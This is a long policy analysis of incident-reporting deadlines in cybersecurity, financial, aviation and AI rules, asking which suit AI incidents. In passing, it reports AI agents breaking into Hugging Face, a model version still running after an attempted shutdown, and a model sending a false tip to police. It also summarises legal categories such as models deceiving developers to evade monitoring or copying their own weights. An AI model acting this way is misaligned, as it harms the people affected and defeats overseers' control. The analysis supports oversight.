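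On paper, CERT-In has the most demanding combination of deadline and scope, with six hours to report and a list of incidents that includes even the scanning of critical networks. Soon afterwards, it published an FAQ that limits the six-hour deadline to more serious incidents and lets organisations send whatever information they have. China's measures similarly let an operator send the basic facts first and add the rest later if it cannot yet determine an incident's cause or likely course.

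NIS2 counts both its 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines from awareness, but DORA counts the 72 hours for its intermediate report from when the firm submits its first notice. A bank that sends its first notice four hours after awareness must send the next report by hour 76, while one that waits the full 24 hours has until hour 96. The bank that reported sooner has 20 fewer hours to investigate. Drafters can avoid this small penalty for prompt reporting by counting every deadline from the same event.

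Weekends also lengthen some of these deadlines. Form 8-K deadlines are counted in business days, so a company that finds an incident material on a Friday has until the next Thursday to report it. If a DORA deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, some firms can wait until noon on the next working day, but banks, clearing houses and trading venues can't do this for their first two reports. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did much of their work over a weekend.

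Few of the rules set a deadline for the authorities that receive reports. Under NIS2, the national authority must reply within 24 hours of an early warning, where possible. The reply must include initial feedback and, if the organisation asks, guidance on how to respond to the incident. In China, the sector regulator has half an hour to report a major incident at critical infrastructure to the national authorities, and provincial offices have an hour to report major incidents at other operators.

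### Awareness, classification and the time in between

Awareness is a less exact moment under European rules than the table implies. Under GDPR guidance, an organisation is aware of a breach once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that personal data has been compromised. It may first carry out a short investigation, during which the clock does not run. The EU's implementing rules under NIS2 for cloud providers and other digital firms use the same test. An alert therefore does not start the clock under either regime, and "awareness" rules differ less from "classification" rules than their wording suggests.

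The rules differ in who judges when the clock starts. Under an awareness rule, a regulator can decide afterwards that an organisation ought to have known earlier, as Ireland's data protection authority did with Twitter. A bug had made some private posts public, and a report of it reached Twitter's American parent on 26 December 2018. The data protection officer did not hear until 7 January, and the company's European arm notified the authority the next day. The authority did not accept the slow internal handover as an excuse. It found that the European arm should have been aware by 3 January at the latest, which made the notice late, and in 2020 it fined the company €450,000.

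Regulation SCI goes further by starting the clock when any of the staff responsible for a system have a reasonable basis to conclude that something has happened, even if they have not told the lawyers. In April 2021 an outside party warned Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, of a possible intrusion through its remote-access system. Staff quickly found malicious code on a device, then took four days to work out the effects, which they decided were trivial. For several days they did not tell the compliance officers at the exchanges that the company owns. Regulation SCI exempts trivial events from immediate notice, but the SEC's position was that the exemption applies only if a firm can tell straight away that an event is trivial, so a firm in doubt must notify the SEC before investigating further. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $10 million.

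A classification rule gives the organisation more control over when the clock starts, and US regulators deliberately chose one for banks. Their first draft of the 36-hour rule started the clock when a bank believed in good faith that a notifiable incident had occurred. The final version starts it when the bank "determines" that one has. This makes the start time easier to prove, because a determination leaves a record, and lets the bank finish its analysis before the 36 hours begin. The regulators said they expected banks to take a reasonable time over the analysis, but did not say how long that was.

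Form 8-K requires companies to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it, so a company cannot avoid the deadline by never making that decision. This is only a partial remedy, because lawyers can dispute what counts as unreasonable delay, whereas an engineer can look up when an alert came in.

### Telling supervisors and telling investors

Eight of the nine rules require the first notice to go to a public authority. Form 8-K requires public disclosure, so that all investors get the same information at the same time. Because the form is meant for investors, its materiality test asks whether a reasonable investor would consider the incident important. The answer depends on the size of the company as well as the harm, so a break-in that ruins a small supplier might be immaterial to the large company whose AI agent caused it.

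A public notice is also harder to write early. A bank can privately tell its supervisor what cause it suspects and correct itself two days later, but a listed company that does this publicly may move its share price twice and face a lawsuit. Attackers can also read the filing, so the SEC does not require technical details that would impede the response.

In November 2023 the ransomware gang ALPHV tried to use the rule as leverage by complaining to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it said it had broken into, had not disclosed the attack. The rule was not yet in force, but the episode shows how a deadline for public disclosure can give extortionists an additional threat that a confidential report to a supervisor would not.

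The SEC's rule lets a company delay its filing if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. AT&T used this provision in 2024. It learned on 19 April that an intruder claimed to have copied customers' call records. The Justice Department twice approved a delay, and the company told the public on 12 July, twelve weeks later. The government knew throughout. This supports having companies report to a supervisor as well as to the public, because a supervisor can act on information that would be harmful to publish.

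Some rules also require firms to notify affected parties directly. Regulation SCI generally requires an exchange to notify members affected by an event. Under the 36-hour rule, a company that provides services to banks must tell its bank customers as soon as possible about an incident that is likely to disrupt those services for four hours or more. DORA requires firms to inform clients when a major incident affects their financial interests. The duty on bank service providers is perhaps the most useful precedent for an AI developer whose model runs inside thousands of other companies, since a provider often knows about a fault before its customers do.

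### How well the clocks work

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has the best public record of reported incidents. The *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), from the three EU-level financial supervisors (the ESAs), covers 3,383 major incidents in the first year, or 0.18 per firm covered by the law. System failures were involved in 51% of them and cybersecurity incidents in 10%. About 29% began with a failure at an outside provider or other third party.

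Each firm affected by a shared failure has to report it separately, so one fault at a provider of banking software can generate dozens of reports. The number of reports jumped in February 2025, when a hardware fault stopped the eurozone's main payment system for about ten hours, and again in April with the blackout in Spain and Portugal. A fault in a widely used AI model would presumably also reach supervisors as many separate reports. DORA's reporting rules allow a provider to send one combined report for all its customers under certain conditions, which would reduce the duplication.

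By 5 February 2026, firms had not sent a final report for about 15% of the major incidents they had notified for 2025, and the ESAs left those incidents out of the analysis. If the 3,383 incidents are the other 85%, roughly 600 had no final report. Few of these can have been too recent for one to be due. A firm that became aware of an incident on 31 December and used all the time allowed would have owed its first notice on 1 January, its intermediate report on 4 January and its final report on 4 February. The rest were overdue, classified late, or kept open by updated intermediate reports, each of which restarts the one-month deadline for the final report. The ESAs do not say how many fall into each group, but they plan to help national supervisors follow up on overdue cases in 2026.

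Data quality was uneven too. The ESAs accepted about 93% of submissions, but they ran only basic checks because the full set of automatic checks was not ready. Some firms typed dates into a field for sums of money. Almost 40% of incidents had a reported cost of zero, which is hard to believe because staff time spent on an incident counts as a cost. Another 15% had no cost entry. For much of the year, one firm applied the classification criteria differently from everyone else, which visibly inflated the figures for its part of the market. These look like the problems of a new system, although banks had a head start because they had reported payment incidents under an earlier law since 2018. Anyone starting an AI reporting scheme should still expect similar problems in the first year.

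The report has no figures on whether first notices arrived on time. About 60% of incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any, which the report credits to "timely detection", but it gives no detection times to support this. Most incidents may have been small however quickly firms detected them. Firms have to state when they detected and classified each incident, so supervisors should be able to calculate at least part of the reporting delay. Publishing the median delay would show whether the four-hour deadline is realistic.

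Even less is public about NIS2. Member states must send anonymised summaries of their incident reports to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, every three months, and ENISA briefs national officials on them every six months. There appear to be no public EU-wide figures on how many reports arrive late or how complete they are, even though the 24-hour early warning is the part of the directive that other lawmakers are most likely to copy.

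Form 8-K filings are public, but good statistics on them are scarce. An unofficial count in compliancehub.wiki's *SEC cybersecurity rules a year of enforcement and investor scrutiny* finds 80 filings about cybersecurity incidents by 54 companies between December 2023 and early 2025, only 26 of them under Item 1.05, the item for material incidents. Companies can voluntarily disclose an incident under another item without deciding whether it is material, and in May 2024 SEC staff encouraged them to do so when they had not made that decision. In those cases, the four-day clock may never have started, even though the company disclosed the incident.

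In the same count, 80 filings came from 54 companies, so 26 were a company's second or later filing. Some of these were amendments, but others may have reported new incidents, so at most about a third of all the filings updated an earlier one. The SEC does not appear to publish its own update rate.

Individual cases show what early filings tend to get wrong. Microsoft detected an intrusion into its email on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began, and filed a week later. On 8 March it amended the filing to say that the intruders had been using information from the emails to get, or try to get, into its source code and internal systems. UnitedHealth filed on 22 February 2024, a day after it discovered the attack on its payments subsidiary Change Healthcare, and attributed the attack to a suspected "nation-state associated" group. Within about a week the company was blaming ALPHV,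 the same criminal gang that had complained about MeridianLink. In January 2025 UnitedHealth estimated that about 190 million people were affected.

The first filing was still useful to pharmacies and hospitals, which needed to know that the system was down and that UnitedHealth had disconnected it. They could act on that without knowing who was responsible. The filing was wrong about who was responsible, but that was the least important detail in the first 24 hours, and neither NIS2's early warning nor the 36-hour rule would have required the company to name a culprit.

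## Reporting deadlines in aviation

Aviation avoids early guesses like UnitedHealth's by leaving the cause out of the first notice and having a separate body investigate it. In the US, an airline notifies the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident immediately, and the NTSB then investigates, often for a year or more. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), orders any changes to aircraft or procedures. NASA collects voluntary reports about less serious events, so a pilot can report a mistake without writing to the FAA.

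The US duty to notify comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), usually called Part 830. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) covers a much wider range of safety events. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, sets the deadlines for investigators in its international standards, *Annex 13* (2024).

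| Report | Who sends it | Start event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US notice | Aircraft operator | The accident or listed incident | Immediately | NTSB |
| US written report | Aircraft operator | The accident | 10 days | NTSB |
| EU report by an individual | Pilot, mechanic, controller or similar | Awareness | 72 hours | Usually the employer |
| EU report by an organisation | The employer | Awareness | 72 hours | National authority or the EU's aviation agency |
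| EU follow-up, if there is a safety risk | The employer | Notification of the event | 30 days for first results; in principle three months for final ones | The same authority |
| ICAO preliminary report | The investigating country | The accident | 30 days | ICAO |
| ICAO final report | The investigating country | The accident | 12 months, if possible | The public |
| NASA voluntary report | Anyone; the deadline matters to those who may have broken a rule | The violation, or when the person knew or should have known of it | 10 days, to keep protection from penalties | NASA |

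### The first notice and the evidence

Part 830 covers every accident, any overdue aircraft that may have crashed, and twelve kinds of serious incident, including a fire in flight, a landing on a taxiway and the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays. A crew or a mechanic can usually recognise these events without knowing what caused them. The notice has nine items, such as the aircraft's position and the number of people hurt, and the operator supplies only what is available. The operator must also file a written report after an accident, but after a serious incident only if the NTSB asks for one.

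Under Part 830, the duty to notify begins when the event occurs, not when the operator becomes aware of it. This is workable because an airline normally learns of a crash or an engine fire within minutes.

Prompt reporting also protects evidence. Holland & Knight's *NTSB Amends Reporting Requirements* (2010) explains that the NTSB added some engine failures to the list because it had lost critical evidence when notices came late. Operators already had to report such failures to the FAA, but NTSB investigators needed to be told directly. Part 830 also requires operators to preserve wreckage, recordings and internal documents. They may disturb the wreckage only to rescue people, prevent further damage to it or protect the public. Evidence can still disappear quickly. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept running and recorded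 over the sounds of the incident because it stored only two hours of audio.

ICAO requires the country where an accident happens to notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, without waiting for complete information. The notice therefore reaches the authorities that oversee other aircraft of the same type, which may have the same fault.

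The EU's 72-hour deadlines are longer because they are mainly meant to help people learn from incidents. If a pilot and an airline each use all the time allowed, the authority hears six days after the pilot noticed the problem. A separate EU regulation also requires accidents and serious incidents to be reported without delay. An AI reporting rule that adopts the 72-hour deadline would therefore be using aviation's deadline for less urgent events.

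The three-month deadline for final follow-up results runs from "notification of the occurrence", which could mean either the pilot's report to the airline or the airline's report to the authority. EASA, the EU's aviation agency, interprets it in its guidance as the report to the authority.

### Voluntary reports to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

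The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976 to fill that gap. Anyone can send it a report, and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what a person who has broken a rule gets in return. The FAA may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend a licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence
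- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days

The reporter's proof of filing is a strip from the top of the form that carries their name. NASA stamps the strip, returns it and keeps no copy. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and may phone the reporter with questions before NASA returns the strip. They remove names and other identifying details and eventually destroy the original report. NASA passes reports about accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still on them. A report to NASA doesn't replace a notice to the NTSB.

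NASA's *Supporting Statement* estimates that ASRS receives about 126,000 reports a year and that airlines forward 85% of them from their own reporting systems. The contract to process the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report. Few reports need urgent action. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports.

NASA can warn others about a hazard but cannot order anyone to fix it. In 2023, for example, it alerted the FAA that two aviation charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA confirmed the error and arranged to correct the charts. A regulator could ignore such an alert, but it would then have the warning on file.

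### Acting before the final report

Final reports often miss their 12-month target. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 551 airliner accidents from 2020 to 2024, of which 59 were fatal. According to Airways, the Foundation found that investigators had released final reports for about 58% of the accidents and only 41% of the fatal ones, although every accident was more than a year old by then. FlightGlobal reports that IATA, the airlines' trade association, separately examined accidents and incidents from 2018 to 2023 and found that 43% still had no final report. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that investigators who miss the target are supposed to publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

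Aviation can tolerate this because urgent findings do not have to wait. The 30-day limit for a preliminary report is a maximum. IFATCA's *Joint Position Paper*, from the air traffic controllers' federation and other aviation bodies, notes that information directly affecting safety must go out as soon as it is available. Investigators can also issue safety recommendations at any stage. These do not bind the regulator, though US law requires the Department of Transportation to respond to NTSB recommendations within 90 days.

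The FAA can issue a binding order, called an airworthiness directive, to inspect, repair, modify or stop flying an aircraft. An emergency directive takes effect when the owner receives it, without the usual public consultation. The day after the Alaska Airlines blowout, the FAA used one to ground 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel. The NTSB published its preliminary report a month later and reached its conclusions on the cause in June 2025. The FAA could see that the other aircraft needed checking before it knew why the panel had come off.

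### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA moved much more slowly in 2018, when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down in response to a single sensor, and if that sensor gave a false reading, it could do so repeatedly. Boeing had not told airline pilots that the software existed.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2018 | A false sensor reading sets off MCAS on a Lion Air flight; the crew switches off the electric trim, which moves the tail, and lands safely |
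| 29 October | The same aircraft crashes minutes after take-off as Flight 610, killing 189 people; Indonesian investigators start work |
| 1 November | Divers recover the flight data recorder |
| 6–7 November | Boeing issues a warning to pilots; the FAA follows with an emergency directive |
| 28 November | Indonesia publishes its preliminary report |
| December | An FAA analysis estimates about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix |
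| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes, killing 157 people |
| 11–13 March | China grounds the MAX, followed by the EU and then the US |
| 4 April | Ethiopia publishes its preliminary report |
| September | The NTSB recommends changes to the way the FAA and manufacturers assess pilots' reactions to failures |
| 25 October | Indonesia publishes its final report on Flight 610 |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA allows the MAX to fly again |
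| December 2022 | Ethiopia publishes its final report |

Indonesia met both ICAO deadlines, publishing its preliminary report after 30 days and its final report just inside a year. The flight recorder had provided useful data within days, and the FAA issued its emergency directive nine days after the crash. The directive gave pilots instructions for responding if the nose kept pitching down, but it did not mention MCAS by name, and it left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came 123 days after the directive. Faster reports would have changed little in that time, because the FAA already had the information and had judged that revised instructions would be enough for the time being.

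The crew on 28 October recorded several faults in the maintenance log, but did not mention that the control column had shaken to warn of a stall, or that they had switched off the electric trim to keep control. Mechanics worked on the faults they knew about and returned the aircraft to service for the next morning. The fastest useful report was the one to the mechanics and the next crew, and it was incomplete. A 24-hour deadline for reporting to an authority would have been too slow to help.

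Boeing also discovered in 2017 that a cockpit alert for disagreement between the sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. It decided that the defect did not affect safety and could wait for a later software update, and told the FAA only after the first crash. A working alert might not have saved Flight 610, but Boeing made that safety decision itself. Financial rules that start the reporting clock when a firm classifies an incident have the same weakness.

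### How far the comparison with AI holds

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) borrows directly from aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous pathogens. Under its proposal, developers would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate emergency containment and later require every relevant developer to make improvements. Ortega argues that failures in all these fields could kill thousands of people within months. That is a good reason for a strong duty to report, but it does not show that aviation's deadlines would work for AI. Whether they would depends more on how soon somebody notices a failure. The proposal also covers only publicly deployed systems, so it would probably have missed the OpenAI tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

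A plane crash is hard to miss, whereas Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police. Under a rule like Part 830, Anthropic would have been late long before it knew it had anything to report, and a developer that never searched its logs might never have been caught. A requirement to report "immediately" can work for AI only if the clock starts when the developer becomes aware of the incident. The EU counts from awareness for lesser aviation events. Many AI incidents resemble these events more than crashes, because often only the people involved know that anything went wrong.

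AI also appears to have no permanent investigator with the NTSB's independence and powers. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommended creating one. OpenAI and Anthropic largely investigated their own incidents in 2026, although Anthropic collected records for METR. A company's final report is not equivalent to one from an outside body with custody of the evidence, even if both arrive after 12 months. Aviation also has to protect the independence of its investigations. In March, ICAO (2026) strengthened its standards to stop conflicts of interest from halting or compromising them. The options it lists include delegating an investigation to another country. The new rules apply from November 2028.

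AI compares more favourably with aviation on records, because AI agents can leave detailed logs. Anthropic was able to search such logs months after the events. But AI has no common standard for what these logs must contain or how long companies must keep them. An AI reporting rule could easily copy Part 830's duty to preserve evidence, and this might matter more than requiring the first notice a few hours sooner.

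An emergency directive works because the FAA knows which aircraft exist and who owns them. Stopping an AI model can be easier if it runs only on the developer's servers, though OpenAI found one version running six days after it thought it had shut down the whole family. Nobody has a full list of who runs a model that anyone can download, so a regulator would have to warn the public and hope the warning reached the people running it. A fast report about such a model is still useful, but the regulator cannot respond to it with anything like a grounding.

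The incentives ASRS offers for reporting may be harder to copy than its 10-day deadline. AI engineers have no licence for a regulator to suspend, so waiving that penalty would give them little reason to report a near miss. Confidentiality would matter more to them, but it would be difficult to provide because only a few companies develop the most advanced models. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among thousands of others, but a useful description of what an AI agent did might identify the company and perhaps the team.

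## Reporting deadlines for AI incidents in current law

AI-specific rules that set a fixed deadline allow between 24 hours and 15 days for a first report. But few of the incidents described so far would clearly have triggered any of these deadlines. Most of the laws apply only after a death, injury or other severe harm, whereas the AI agents that misbehaved in 2026 mostly gained unauthorized access to systems.

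The table covers the main rules as they stood in early December 2026. Two are articles of the EU's AI Act. One of them sets no deadlines, but a voluntary Code of Practice supplies them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most capable models. The US federal entries are a demand from the White House and voluntary guidelines from NIST, NSA and CISA.

| Rule | Start event | Threshold | First report | Follow-ups | Recipient | Confidentiality |
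|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one; outer limit from awareness | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties | Immediately, and within 2, 10 or 15 days | A complete report if the first was incomplete; no date | National market surveillance authority | Officials must protect confidential information |
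| AI Act, Article 55 | None stated | A "serious incident", as in Article 73 | "Without undue delay" | None stated | The EU's AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | As for Article 73 |
| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Awareness that the company's model was involved | As in Article 73, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Every 4 weeks while unresolved; final report within 60 days of resolution | AI Office | As for Article 73 |
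| SB 53 | Discovery | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional | State emergency office; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Exempt from public-records requests |
| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | The same four kinds | 72 hours | Optional | New office in the state's financial regulator | Broadly as in California |
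| White House demand | None reported | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | None reported | Federal officials | None reported |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidelines (voluntary) | No binding one | Control incidents and near misses | No binding deadline | After-action report | Affected parties, government and the public | Guidelines cannot guarantee any |

### Article 73 and the causal link

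The EU AI Act's *Article 73* applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning companies that develop AI for uses such as ranking job applicants or emergency calls. A provider must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The latest permitted date depends on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries
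- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident

A company gets five times as long to report a death as a power cut. These deadlines match those in the EU's rules for medical devices, where doctors may need time to work out why a patient died.

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report immediately once it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link.

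Suppose software that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack low in the queue, and the caller dies. The software company learns of the death the same day, and on day 3 one of its engineers suspects that the ranking contributed. The company must report then rather than wait until day 10. Now suppose nobody suspects the software until day 19. The ten-day limit runs from when the provider "becomes aware of the serious incident". If that means knowing about the death, the report was due on day 10, before anyone suspected the software. If it means knowing that the software may have led to the death, the ten days begin on day 19 and hardly matter, because the company has to report as soon as it suspects this anyway. The second reading fits better with the Act's definition of a serious incident, in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to the harm, but it also rewards a company for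 being slow to investigate.

The time limit can also start when the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, becomes aware of the incident. If the ambulance service knew on day 0 and told the software company on day 8, the company might have only two days left to report. Another article of the Act requires deployers to tell providers immediately.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Aviation has a similar rule about wreckage. The authority that receives the report must take appropriate measures within seven days. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

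It is hard to tell whether these deadlines apply yet. The Act set Article 73 to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments separate from the data-protection proposal still under negotiation. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendments postponed the high-risk obligations in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The trade association Leaseurope lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

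Article 73 is in the ninth chapter, so its start date was not postponed. But it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed. Probably nobody has to report under Article 73 before December 2027, though a regulator might argue otherwise. The deployer's duty to alert the provider was also postponed.

The Act also required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft that September, announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and closed the consultation on 7 November. Its Omnibus proposal later that month, held by the Council of the EU, listed the guidance as still in preparation. No final version appears to have followed, and the postponement has made it much less urgent.

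Critics had asked for substantial changes to the draft. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* objects that it assumes one system, one failure and one causal chain. The objection is fair for incidents in which agents from different companies interact, because each provider could honestly say that its own system had not caused the harm. It matters less for the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved many agents but a single developer.

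### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 applies to the models underlying such systems. It requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The report is due "without undue delay", with no set number of days, so neither a company nor the AI Office can calculate an exact due date. Schwab and colleagues argue that a duty with no stated period has no point at which a company can breach it, which is a little too strong because courts often decide what counts as undue delay.

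The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission approved in 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, but Meta refused. The Code allows 2, 10 and 15 days for roughly the same harms as Article 73, and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. These include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment.

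The Code's deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. This avoids the uncertainty about awareness in Article 73, but the reporting period can start late. OpenAI linked the break-in at Hugging Face to its agents on 20 July 2026, so its deadline under the Code would have been 25 July, two weeks after the agents first took internal data.

The first report covers the dates of the incident (or the best estimate), the harm, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. If the company does not know something yet, it has to record that. An analysis of the root cause can come later. While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolution. The final deadline therefore depends on what counts as resolved. If the break-in at Hugging Face was resolved when OpenAI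 shut down the last version of the model on 29 July, the final report was due by 27 September. The deadline would be later if the incident was resolved only when OpenAI finished investigating.

The Code lets a company add similar incidents to its report on the first one, as long as it meets the first one's deadlines. This partly settles whether a recurring failure needs a new deadline each time.

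Near misses mostly fall outside incident reporting. Schwab and colleagues explain that the Code defines them but leaves the provider to judge whether one has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. If it has, the AI Office will most likely learn of it through an update to the provider's safety documents.

### California and New York

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

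- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

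If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. This duty covers only critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have happened already, so it is less likely to give warning of a first injury than of later ones. For example, if a model has escaped its developer's control and is interfering with a hospital's systems, but nobody is hurt yet, the duty applies only if the model also deceived its developer in the way the fourth kind describes.

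The legal think tank LawAI notes that a developer's report has to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model and a "short and plain" description. The developer may amend the report but doesn't have to, and SB 53 doesn't authorise the emergency office to demand a follow-up or a technical investigation. The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but not to other developers exposed to the same failure. The public gets an anonymised annual summary.

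New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. The 72 hours can start before the developer is certain that an incident has occurred, because facts that support a reasonable belief are enough. A developer that has to report in both states may have to file in New York up to 12 days before its California deadline, so New York's deadline may become the effective one for the whole country. New York's law is not much broader in scope than California's. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that both laws and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically.

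California may change its definition of a reportable incident. Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend amendments that would cover loss-of-control incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. LawAI proposes making events such as an autonomous cyberattack reportable when they occur, whether or not anyone is harmed. It also wants developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures, since otherwise a company could avoid the 15-day deadline by not looking for incidents.

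### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

On 9 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its account of unintended actions by its models, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and remedy any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The task force held its first formal meeting a few days later. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "[a] failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

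The White House task force's demand for AI incident disclosure has little legal force of its own. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force called disclosure a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no enforcement mechanism or penalties. A task force statement cannot create a legal duty for private companies. Congress would have to pass a law, or an agency would have to make a rule under an existing one. The administration can apply pressure in other ways, such as through federal contracts, and a company might well comply without a legal duty.

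It is also unclear when the clock for reporting "immediately" starts. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip. That is hardly immediate if the clock starts at discovery, but a company could argue that it needed the time to establish what its model had done.

Hoefer reports that the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. No finished process appears to be public. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report. On 3 December, the task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of their accord, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control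 Deadlines* (2026). The accord is nonbinding. The task force has urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidelines on 16 October, a week after the demand. The guidelines mainly address organisations that train or test capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Three of the ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The guidelines also recommend a channel for outsiders to report control incidents to the company. Hugging Face could have used such a channel, since its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

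The agencies want companies to set their own criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, and they list severity scores as an area for future work. For now, two companies that follow the guidelines could therefore grade the same incident differently. Hoefer notes that the guidelines also call for tamper-resistant logs, root cause analysis and stronger controls before agents resume work, which is far more than the short description that SB 53 requires.

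A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would set a binding 72-hour reporting deadline. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that an earlier bill allowed 15 days, and that three of the new bill's four reporting triggers would apply even if no harm had occurred.

The binding AI laws would have required little reporting about the hypothetical invoice agent. Matching invoices is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. The company that ran the agent had not developed the model, so Article 55, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not have applied to it. The developer might have had to report to the AI Office if the break-in at the supplier counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code's five-day deadline would have started only when the developer learned that its model was involved, and these laws did not require the company running the agent to inform the developer.

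### Twenty other jurisdictions

Few other governments have gone further. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the US or China, and found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious incidents. Eight jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, had none. France and Germany had none of their own and rely on EU law.

They treat a working duty as a chain of four elements: a recipient, a trigger, a period and a consequence for failing to report. Nineteen of the 27 provisions state no consequence. Six set a definite period:

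- six hours, in each of two sets of guidelines from India's CERT-In
- 72 hours, in a resolution on the use of generative AI in Brazil's courts
- the tiers in Article 73, in the Omnibus amendment that carries them over, and in the Code of Practice

Only three provisions set both a reporting deadline and a consequence for missing it: Article 73, the Omnibus amendment and the Brazilian resolution. The Omnibus amendment makes certain providers report to the AI Office instead of national authorities. The Brazilian resolution requires public bodies to report to another part of the same state.

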